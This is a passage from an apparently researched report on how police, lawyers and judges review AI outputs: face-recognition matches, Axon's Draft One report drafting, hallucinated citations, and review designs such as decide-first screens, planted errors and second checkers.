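Meredith's wording attributes to the AI a conclusion it could not have reached. A face search estimates how similar two faces are. Someone at the police department had to infer that Osorio was the man at the bank and had therefore committed fraud. If the detective inferred this from the match alone, the match in effect determined whom to arrest.

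The ruling will protect few suspects if a lineup counts as corroboration. In August 2025 another federal judge, Judith Levy, dismissed Woodruff's suit against the Detroit officer who prepared the warrant. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Levy found the arrest troubling "for many reasons", but that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out. A victim had also picked out Woodruff's photograph, which did not happen in Osorio's case as he describes it. A detective who wanted to avoid Kilmer's position could therefore take the match to a witness. In the worked example, that step reduces the share of innocent suspects only from 33 to 26 per cent.

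### Rules that require corroboration

Detroit's rule addresses this problem most directly. When the city settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, it agreed that police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a lineup that directly followed one. Detectives need independent, reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold a lineup. The agreement also requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of earlier cases in which police used it to obtain a warrant.

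Detroit's police chiefs have blamed the wrongful arrests on detectives more than on the software. In 2020 James Craig, then the chief, estimated that face recognition used by itself would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time. The figure was not a test result, and he was arguing that detectives must do the rest of the work. His successor, James White, called the Woodruff case very poor investigative work.

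The chiefs are right that officers decide whether to make an arrest after a match, and a careful detective could have cleared most of these suspects with a few phone calls. However, the experiments show that a score or label predictably changes how people compare faces, including people who are good at it. A police force that gives detectives face recognition can expect some of them to defer to it, so whoever bought the tool and set the procedures is partly responsible for the mistakes.

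Most rules are less specific than Detroit's. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), an association of local governments, says that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. It also says that violations can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges, which seems intended to keep the policy out of civil lawsuits. Osorio relies on the Constitution instead. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

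A police officer can know that a face recognition match needs corroboration and still make an arrest without it. In Reno, Nevada, an officer named Jager arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's face recognition system matched him to someone else. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes Killinger's complaint, which says that Jager took full responsibility when he testified in January 2026, and that he accepted that such an arrest required corroboration and there was none.

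Detroit's ban on going straight from a match to a lineup may work better than a general duty to corroborate, because a supervisor can check the dates in the case file to see whether the detective had other evidence before the witness saw the photograph. Supervisors must still decide how strong that evidence has to be. If they accept something true of thousands of people, such as an address on the same side of the city, a lookalike could still end up in the lineup.

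## Police reports and court documents drafted by AI

Drafting software gives a police officer a finished, fluent account of events to approve, whereas a risk score is one of several things a judge weighs before deciding. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) explains that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and influences decisions from pretrial detention to plea bargains. A draft may also affect the officer's memory, since an officer who reads a fluent account of an arrest may later remember the account instead of the arrest itself.

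### From body camera to signed report

The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, which Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, announced in April 2024. Associated Press (2024) described an Oklahoma City sergeant who, after a search for suspects, used it to draft a report that would normally have taken him 30 to 45 minutes to write.

The officer first chooses a body camera recording and enters a few details, such as the type of incident and whether she arrested anyone. The software transcribes the audio and sends the transcript, with Axon's instructions, to a large language model from OpenAI (GPT-4 in the early versions). The model writes a first-person narrative without using the video. Brackets mark where the officer should add something. She edits the draft, signs a statement that she has reviewed it, and copies the text into her department's records system.

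In 2025, the digital rights group EFF investigated what records remain after an officer uses AI to draft a report. The department had the final report and a log showing that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but the draft disappeared when she closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Axon defended the practice in a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, saying that police have always kept only the final, approved report and that officers remain fully responsible for it.

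EFF replies that when an officer revises her own words, the report has one author, whereas Draft One adds a second. If a signed report contains a false statement and the draft is gone, nobody can establish whether the software or the officer invented it. An officer who lied can then blame the software, and an officer who corrected the draft has no way to prove it.

### False sentences and missing facts

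Suppose the officer arresting Farrow explains the accusation, and Farrow says "yeah" a few times to show that he is listening. The draft states that he agreed he had broken into the pharmacy. If the officer keeps that sentence, she makes an error of commission. She has a fair chance of catching the mistake because the sentence is in front of her.

Suppose that Farrow walks with a bad limp, while the burglar in the pharmacy video vaulted the counter. Nobody mentions the limp aloud, so it is not in the transcript or the draft. The officer has not seen the video, so she doesn't know that the limp matters. If she leaves it out, she makes an error of omission that checking the draft against the audio will not reveal. When Farrow's lawyer asks her about the limp a year later, she may no longer remember how he walked.

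Officers who write their own reports also leave things out, but they work from memory, which includes what they saw. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast for justice professionals, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn points out that a witness's sweating or nervous glances can matter more than what the witness says, especially if the witness is lying. Officers can describe these signs aloud for the microphone, and some departments train them to, but an officer is unlikely to say in front of a suspect that the suspect seems to be lying.

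The criminologist Ian Adams, a former police officer, argued in the same podcast that writing is a way of thinking, so officers who only review a text will probably remember less of the event. This is plausible, but it is expert opinion based on general research about memory, and neither he nor Quinn cited an experiment that tested what officers remember after using Draft One. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that officers who testify months or years later typically rely on their reports. A court could then hear the software's version twice, once in the report and again from an officer who had used it to refresh her memory.

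In an ACLU paper, *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, Stanley (2024) adds that an officer's memory and a recording are two separate pieces of evidence. A report drafted from the recording leaves a court with only the recording and a summary of it. The software might also pick up a remark the officer never heard, which she could then use to justify a search she had no lawful reason to make at the time. Part of this objection applies equally to officers watching their footage before writing, which Stanley also opposes.

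### Draft One's built-in checks

Axon offers several features meant to make officers read what they sign. Besides the bracketed blanks, a department can require officers to write a minimum amount of the text themselves. It can also have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, for the officer to find and delete. By default, the software was not supposed to draft reports about felonies or arrests.

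Departments have switched off many of these features. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies would not use the planted sentences, and other executives as saying that most agencies then using Draft One used it for all incidents. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) summarises an investigation by the journalist Tekendra Parmar, who found that many departments trying the tool did not disclose that AI had written their reports. EFF also found that, at least three times, a software bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

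There appears to be no independent test of whether any of these features helps officers catch real mistakes. The planted sentences show whether an officer has looked at the page, but an officer who skims it could delete the sentence about the squirrel and still miss the false confession. Real errors are occasionally as absurd as the planted ones. A sociologist told CTV News that a Draft One report in Utah said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The blanks are the only feature aimed at omissions, and they help only if the software can detect from the transcript that something is missing. An officer can also delete them without filling them in.

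### Speed and quality

The main selling point is speed, which an officer can always gain by checking less. Axon's publicity quoted an officer as saying that colleagues using Draft One spent 82 per cent less time on reports. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use the tool and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from when an officer opened the form to when she submitted it.

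The tool made no significant difference to how long reports took. The main estimate was that it saved about 30 minutes, but a few reports stayed open for so long that the plausible range ran from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost, so this result alone could not rule out a large benefit. A more informative analysis left out the longest 5 per cent of reports. In that analysis, officers without the tool averaged 47 minutes and officers with it took about 3 minutes longer, with a plausible range from 4 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower. An 82 per cent saving would have been about 38 minutes, which is far outside that range.

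The researchers suggest that the narrative may be too small a part of the job for the tool to save much time, since officers must also enter details of every person and piece of property. They timed whole reports, so their results don't show how carefully officers reviewed the drafts. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. According to EFF, the deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing drafts reduced the savings.

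Officers were poor judges of whether the tool saved them time. In a survey after the Manchester trial, 48 per cent of those who had used it said it had saved them time, according to *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025). Their supervisors also thought the reports had become better and more complete.

Supervisors who did not know which reports involved AI were less impressed. In a later experiment, Adams and others gave 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of which had started as AI drafts, to 92 reviewers. All were sergeants or above, with an average of almost 22 years' experience of approving reports. They identified the AI-assisted reports no better than chance. They found no overall difference in quality, but rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. Adams estimated, as quoted by the ACLU, that AI assistance moved a typical report from the 50th percentile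 for accuracy to about the 36th.

The evidence on accuracy is suggestive but not strong, because the reviewers judged how accurate a report seemed without comparing it with the recording. The researchers also point out that the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six measures, and that six results in the same direction would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time if the measures were independent (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). But the measures were not independent, because a reviewer who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything.

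Reviewers approved only about 22 per cent of reports, so they were plainly not signing whatever they received. But they approved AI-assisted reports at the same rate as others, despite rating the AI-assisted ones less accurate and less complete. The ACLU takes the ratings as a sign that experienced managers are not fooled by polished prose, but this does little to help a defendant if the managers approve the reports anyway.

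Axon has reported better results. According to its write-up, it asked 24 outside experts to rate ten narratives each without knowing which involved Draft One. Adams and colleagues say that the company found better terminology and coherence, with similar completeness and objectivity, and that someone independent should verify this. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but even a better model cannot include a detail, such as a limp, that is missing from the transcript.

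### The match that West Midlands Police never checked

Police in Britain used an AI assistant for research and got false information. In October 2025, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police, a safety advisory group in Birmingham advised the football club Aston Villa to give no tickets to visiting fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. A police report to the group, dated 24 October, stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place.

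Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported his preliminary findings to the home secretary in a letter, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). The chief constable had told inspectors and MPs that the force did not use AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a model outputs as if it were fact. The chief constable had blamed "one individual doing one Google search", according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database (2026). He later apologised to MPs.

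The official dates do not support the view that the AI error was a reason for the ban, though news coverage tended to present it as one and OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) does so in its title. The group gave its advice on 16 October, and the police briefing that day did not mention the invented match. The report containing the match came eight days later. Cooke says that the inaccuracies would have been in commanders' minds when they made their recommendation, but he does not say when anyone ran the Copilot search. The false claim could still have done harm, because the group planned to use the report to reconsider the question.

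Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and traced only the West Ham match to AI. In others, the report exaggerated what Dutch police had said about disorder in Amsterdam in 2024. For example, it said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, when someone had thrown a Maccabi fan into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, had influenced the force's assessment. Some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Nobody whose job was to check such claims was involved, though anyone who had looked up West Ham's fixtures would have found the mistake.

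### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have made similar mistakes with legal research, including in criminal cases. In 2023 a lawyer for Michael Cohen, who had once been Donald Trump's lawyer, asked a federal court in New York to end Cohen's supervised release early and cited three cases that did not exist. Cohen had got them from Google's Bard chatbot, and his lawyer filed them without looking them up. Judge Jesse Furman found no bad faith and declined to punish either man.

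In August 2025 a senior defence barrister, Rishi Nathwani, apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, for AI-generated errors in a document submitted in a teenager's murder case, including invented quotations and citations. The defence team had checked the first few citations, found them correct and assumed the rest were too. The prosecutor also received the document but did not check it. The judge's staff discovered the problem when they could not find the cited cases. Prosecutors make such mistakes too. Later that year the district attorney of Nevada County, California, acknowledged that his office had withdrawn a filing after a prosecutor's use of AI led to an inaccurate citation.

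The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a civil suit over an injury on a flight. In 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had signed it without reading any of the cases. Judges' offices have also missed errors. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings in civil cases. They later explained that an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools, and that the drafts had been made public before the usual review.

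These errors were easy to catch, since anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute that a case does not exist. The reviewers mostly missed them because they did not look. In court, the opposing side and the judge may also check a citation for their own reasons. A police report has fewer such readers, and no database lists what Farrow said to the officer, so similar errors in police reports are probably more likely to go unnoticed.

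### Whether police have surrendered their judgment

Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, explains such failures in policing more broadly. Cognitive surrender means adopting a machine's answer in place of one's own reasoning, and agnotology is the study of how ignorance arises and persists. Vagle begins with Angela Lipps, whom police jailed after a facial recognition search. He argues that the police set aside laborious investigation for the quick advice of "an oracular computer program", without knowing how the software had reached its result. He worries that police rely on systems with no agency of their own when so much is at stake, and he calls for ways to hold people accountable.

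The Lipps case only partly fits this account. The detective compared the faces himself, so he used his own judgment, though poorly. In the West Midlands, officers accepted a football match that Copilot had invented, but they produced most of the report's false statements without it. Nathwani's team checked at first and then stopped, which is closer to complacency than surrender. Supervisors who reject nearly four in five reports are still using their judgment, even if they overlook the particular weaknesses of AI drafts.

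Vagle's concern about ignorance has stronger support. If officers were signing Draft One's drafts without checking them, their reports would closely match the drafts, errors included. Departments could not check for this because Axon had chosen not to keep the drafts. Some could not even identify which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required officers to disclose their use of Draft One and could search reports for the disclosure.

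### Refusing, labelling and keeping drafts

Some prosecutors have refused all AI-drafted reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept them for now, though it hoped they would become reliable. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), from a network of reform-minded prosecutors, objects that even the police cannot inspect the software's algorithms. The ACLU opposes AI drafting but would accept a tool that transcribed and tidied an officer's own spoken account, if the department kept the audio. Adams thinks the tools are too useful to reject, but wants officers to begin with their own notes and finish by editing every sentence.

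Utah was the first state to require police to disclose the use of AI in their reports. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 2025, requires reports written partly or wholly with generative AI to include a disclosure, and the author must certify that they have checked the report for accuracy. The law does not require anyone to keep the AI draft, so readers cannot see what the officer changed. They learn only that AI was involved, which even experienced supervisors could not detect on their own.

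California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, goes further. According to the text on FindLaw, the report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. Before the law passed, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply.

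A retained draft is most useful for catching errors of commission. If the draft of Farrow's report says that he agreed he had broken in, his lawyer can see that the sentence came from the software and compare it with the recording. A supervisor could do the same for a sample of reports and calculate what share of false sentences officers had removed. The draft helps less with omissions such as the limp, which appears in neither version. Only the body camera video or the officer's memory could supply that detail, and someone would first have to think of checking.

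The California law also has gaps. It does not cover Axon's hidden instructions to the model, which Adams believes should be open to scrutiny because they shape every report. Its definition of AI refers to systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. That might exclude typing notes into an ordinary chatbot, and would probably exclude a Copilot search like the one in the West Midlands.

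Neither law requires departments to switch on the planted sentences or any other built-in check. A second Utah bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required them to publish which of these settings they used and whether officers could turn them off. The state Senate passed it 28–0 in February 2026. The House sent it back in March without passing it, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (*Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026).

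## Changing how the reviewer sees and checks the output

Axon's planted sentences are one example of a wider group of designs meant to make reviewers think before they approve an output. Psychologists call many of these designs cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt a quick judgment at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or an enforced pause. Most of the evidence comes from online volunteers, and researchers have tested few of these designs on working judges or officers.

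### Deciding before seeing the output

To prevent anchoring, the reviewer records her own answer before seeing the software's, and may then revise it. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) supports the idea that order matters. In a general estimation task, people who saw a starting figure before the facts gave estimates that were, on average, 51 per cent of the way from that figure to the true value, compared with 68 per cent for people who saw the figure after the facts. The paper's stated effect size is smaller than these averages imply, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

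Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test of the design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 online volunteers to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some volunteers had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

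When the AI was wrong, volunteers who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation removed the ingredient it named 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those using the forcing designs. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a pause.

The improvement was also incomplete. On the questions the AI got wrong, volunteers chose the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time with an immediate suggestion, 27 per cent with forcing and 49 per cent with no AI. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference (57 per cent correct, against 56 with an immediate suggestion). A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so these averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 per cent with forcing. That fall may be due to chance, but it would also fit reviewers becoming more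 suspicious of every output without getting better at telling right from wrong.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test that was closer to a courtroom. In it, 150 online volunteers in Spain read witness testimony and judged whether defendants were likely to be guilty. In one case the AI contradicted the testimony. Of the volunteers who judged that case before seeing the AI's answer, 66 per cent were accurate, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged it afterwards.

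But when the volunteers who had judged first saw the wrong output and had to confirm or change it, their accuracy fell to 43 per cent, which was not significantly better than the 34 per cent among people who had started with the AI's answer. A second experiment, with 260 volunteers and nine cases, had a similar result. After seeing the output, 31 per cent of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

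Some studies of forecasting have been more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which participants predicted pretrial risk most accurately when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. But an output shown after a first estimate can also influence experts. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues moved their estimates about halfway to the AI's figure.

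So a reviewer's first answer can be much better than the final one, and an agency wastes it if the reviewer overwrites it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should decide first, the AI should then offer a second opinion, and a third person should examine any disagreement. This takes staff time. It may also lose some of the benefit of correct outputs. Seeing a correct output first helped volunteers in the smaller experiment but not in the larger one.

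### Revealing evidence in a fixed order

Forensic scientists have a stricter version called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner analyses the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's fingerprint. The examiner then receives other relevant information in stages and documents any change of opinion. This guards against circular reasoning, in which someone who has seen a clear print starts to find its features in a smudge. According to Itiel Dror's *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach after it wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield.

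An expanded version of the method also ranks information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting.

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how the Dutch national police have built a similar order into their fingerprint system. Examiners see the reference print only after they have analysed the mark, the candidate list contains no names, and examiners cannot work on cases from their own region. This shows that professionals can work this way, but the paper describes the procedure without testing its effects in an experiment.

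In a study of risk assessment, delaying irrelevant information did not reduce the bias it caused. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) taught 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, to use a reoffending scale on a fictional man imprisoned for rape. Some received only the facts the scale required. Others also received irrelevant details, either before or after they applied the scale. The details drew people's final assessments away from the scale's result, and the data were about six times as likely if delaying the details had no effect as if it reduced this bias.

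Two advocates of the method, Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, objected that the method calls for leaving irrelevant details out altogether. They also pointed out that the experiment told participants the correct score, which real assessors never hear. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, replied that a psychologist assessing risk usually has little guidance on which information to leave out. They agreed that researchers still need to test experts and other parts of the method, such as documenting each change of opinion. Their reply also applies to bail, since a judge will hear the police account of the arrest whatever order the information comes in.

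In that experiment, Oberlader and Verschuere also reversed the decide-first order, putting the scale before the rest of the file to protect the assessment from human prejudice. Agudo and colleagues put the output last to keep the machine's mistakes from influencing the human. A court has to know which of these problems it has before it chooses an order. Showing the score last makes sense where the score predicts poorly, as it did for missed court dates in Dane County. The argument for showing it early is stronger where judges disregard release recommendations more often for Black defendants, as in Kentucky.

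Either order needs someone to read the file in advance and decide what to hold back, and that person's choices can introduce bias too. For crime scenes, the recent review *Decision-making at the crime scene* concludes that it remains unclear how investigators could put the method into practice.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help reviewers catch wrong answers by letting them check the reasons behind an output. Early results were disappointing. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made online volunteers more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content.

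Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their online volunteers solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers when it gave an explanation that was easy to check. The two results are compatible if people use an explanation to test an answer only when that is much less work than doing the task themselves.

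*First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI can help people rely on it more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but can also lead them to follow it when it is wrong. A chatbot that answers a judge's doubts about a bail score might therefore persuade her to drop a valid doubt.

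The PSA printout passes the effort test only for the facts behind the score, which a judge can check quickly. If checking them makes her feel that she has also checked the forecast, the explanation has made her overconfident.

### Confidence figures, scores and ranks

Software can also display its confidence level so that the reviewer can focus on doubtful outputs. *First Impressions* cites research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the level warranted. But when Buçinca and colleagues showed volunteers a message stating the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, they did no better than volunteers who saw only an explanation.

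For face searches, some researchers want to do the reverse and hide the confidence scores. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* supports this less than its main result suggests. The randomly assigned scores changed how similar the faces looked to its 149 online volunteers, but not whom they picked. Among volunteers who chose someone, about a third picked each of the candidates labelled 98, 90 and 84.

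A criminal record had more influence than a score. The candidate whom the researchers had randomly described as guilty of similar crimes received 51 per cent of the choices, about twice as many as either other candidate. This suggests that police should hide candidates' records before they deal with scores. However, the comparison is uncertain because one task used white faces and the other Black faces.

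The evidence for hiding ranks is stronger, because Dror's earlier experiment found that the order of a list influenced working fingerprint examiners. Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch police were considering removing scores and shuffling candidates but wanted more research first. But if the right print is nearly always at the top of a list of 20, an examiner usually finds it on the first comparison. Shuffling the list would raise the average to 10.5 comparisons and show her many more lookalikes before she reached the right print. A compromise is to hide the scores until she has recorded a choice, then reveal them and log any change.

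### A second checker

A second checker is meant to catch what the first missed through inattention or deference. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose 100 of the face matches police receive are wrong, and a match goes no further if either of two checkers rejects it. Half of the wrong matches are close lookalikes. A checker who compares photographs catches 20 per cent of the lookalikes and 80 per cent of the rest, or 50 of the 100 overall. If the two checkers were fully independent, the second would catch half of the 50 the first missed, bringing the total to 75. But both compare the same photographs and struggle with the lookalikes, which make up 40 of the 50 missed. The second checker catches 8 of those 40 and 8 of the other 10, bringing the total to only 66.

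A second checker who looks at phone records instead would not be misled by a resemblance. If she also catches half of the wrong matches, the pair does reach 75. The table shows the results of the review formula for these figures, assuming that each checker independently rejects 5 per cent of the 200 right matches by mistake.

| Who checks | Wrong matches left | Right matches rejected | Total errors |
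| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person, photographs | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Two people, but the second copies the first | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Two people, same photographs, answers hidden from each other | 34 | 19.5 | 53.5 |
| Two people, one with photographs and one with phone records | 25 | 19.5 | 44.5 |

Hiding the first answer from a second reviewer therefore helps, but giving that reviewer different evidence helps more. The EU requires two people to verify some identifications separately, but it does not require them to use different evidence.

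Experiments support the concern about copying. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, the 195 online volunteers got an average of 4.5 out of 6 right when the invented super-recogniser wrongly said that the faces did not match, compared with 4.9 when they heard no verdict. A wrong "match" also lowered accuracy compared with no verdict, but not significantly. The study therefore showed a clearer risk of missing a real culprit than of confirming an innocent suspect.

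Skitka and her colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two people watching the same simulated flight were as likely as one person to miss problems or follow wrong instructions. But Dowsett and Burton found that pairs matched faces better than individuals, possibly because the weaker partner yielded to the stronger. Discussion can therefore be useful, provided both people record their own answers first.

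In the Dutch fingerprint system, two more examiners analyse the mark after a possible match, without seeing each other's work. If they disagree, three others can examine it separately and then meet, and if they still differ, the most cautious opinion prevails. Up to eight people can work on a single mark. Before starting the three-examiner stage, the laboratory asks whether the police need it, and often they do not, because the same person has already been identified from other prints.

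### Reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding

Many agencies ask officials for an explanation only when they disagree with the tool, which makes agreement the easier choice. In Catalan prisons, a second person must validate any change an official makes to RisCanvi's risk estimate. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that officials there disagree with the tool only 3.2 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how much of that agreement comes from the extra step, but the rule gives a busy official a reason not to object.

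Asking for a written reason whether the reviewer approves or rejects the output would remove the imbalance and require some thought about each approval. The nearest evidence is on accountability in general. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The students did not have to write reasons, and there appears to be no direct test with judges or officers.

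This takes time, since two minutes per case adds 80 minutes to a list of 40 bail hearings. People under pressure will also write "agree, high risk" every time. A useful rule would require a fact that the output does not already contain, such as that an employer spoke for Farrow at the hearing. Dutch fingerprint examiners do something similar when they mark the matching features on the image for the court, which lets another expert check them.

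Written reasons also may not reveal what influenced the decision, as the war crimes experiment with federal judges showed.

### Planted errors

Complacency grows when a reviewer goes a long time without finding a mistake, so an agency can deliberately plant some. The officer in the earlier example, who caught half of the mistakes in her drafts, had a 60 per cent chance of finding no mistakes in her first 50 drafts. If her department planted three more wrong drafts per 100 and she caught half of those as well, the chance would fall to 28 per cent (0.975⁵⁰).

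Planted errors also measure how well people review. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recommends adding to candidate lists the faces of people who could not be guilty, such as people who had died before the crime. Suppose each list has five real candidates and one planted face that looks just as similar, and officers pick the planted face in 4 searches out of 100. Each innocent real candidate should be picked about as often. Each list has four or five of them, depending on whether it includes the culprit, so police could estimate, without knowing who committed any of the crimes, that officers are probably picking an innocent real candidate in another 16 to 20 searches.

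This remains a proposal for face searches. Dror and his colleagues inserted thousands of prepared lists into fingerprint examiners' ordinary work, so the method is at least practical. But planted errors have to resemble real ones, which Draft One's flying squirrel did not, and someone must keep them out of case files. They might also teach reviewers to distrust good outputs. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* includes a model in which judges follow a score less as they see more of its errors, though this effect is assumed, not measured.

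### Training

Agencies like training because it doesn't change the software or the workload, but the results for face matching are poor. A review of 12 studies, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found no overall improvement in accuracy among people who had taken professional courses, and lower accuracy in half of the studies. Many users have had no training. A US government audit found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

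Training people about automation bias may work slightly better. In the simulated flights that compared pairs with individuals, it reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, probably because a warning can prompt someone to question an instruction on the screen but does not reveal what the screen has left out. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which steps taken during diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

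Training cannot reduce the backlog of cases. The most useful thing to teach reviewers may be how accurate the tool has been where they work. Agudo and colleagues report that only 18 per cent of prisoners RisCanvi rated high risk went on to reoffend, and that staff do not see this figure when they use the system.

### One face match and one bail score

In Farrow's case, these designs would have an analyst describe the burglar's face from the pharmacy still before the search, noting features such as the ears or a scar. The system would then show her the candidates and one planted face in random order, without names, scores or criminal records. She would record a choice or reject them all. A colleague would do the same without knowing her answer.

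If both chose Farrow, a detective would look for evidence unrelated to his appearance, such as his phone's location, and write down what it showed before anyone applied for a warrant. If time allowed only one of these steps, the search for other evidence would be the one to keep, because only it could reveal that both analysts had chosen a lookalike.

At the bail hearing, the judge would read the file, listen to both lawyers and record a provisional decision with a reason. She would open the PSA printout only after that, check the nine facts and make her final decision. A second judge for every hearing would be too expensive, but a court could ask for one whenever the first judge changed a release to a detention after seeing the score. In Dane County, seeing the score raised judges' agreement with it by about 6 percentage points. At that rate, at least two decisions in a list of 40 would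 become harsher or more lenient, and a colleague could probably review the harsher ones the same day.

The court should not plant false scores in live cases, since an error could put someone in jail. It could use closed cases in a training session instead, although judges who know they are practising may be more careful than usual.

### When reviewers resent the extra steps

Busy people dislike extra steps and find ways around them. Police departments have switched off many of Draft One's checks. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, volunteers rated the forcing designs as more complex than designs that showed the AI's suggestion immediately. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and reduce performance. A judge could type "release" into the first box at every hearing and make her real decision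 after seeing the score. This might be worse than having no first box, because the record would suggest an independent judgment she never made.

One reply is that popularity is a bad guide to which screen design to use. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they did when it was wrong. An agency that lets its staff choose the most comfortable screen may end up with the one on which they miss the most errors.

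It is more practical to use fewer steps and put them where a mistake would deprive someone of their liberty. An officer should write down her reasons before an arrest, but need not do so for every candidate she rejects. Software can also withhold the output until she has entered an answer. Time stamps will reveal evasion if she always takes one second, but they can't make her think. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing on the full task helped volunteers who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while the others' rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could have been chance. Some reviewers may therefore need more time or a smaller caseload before a better screen helps them.

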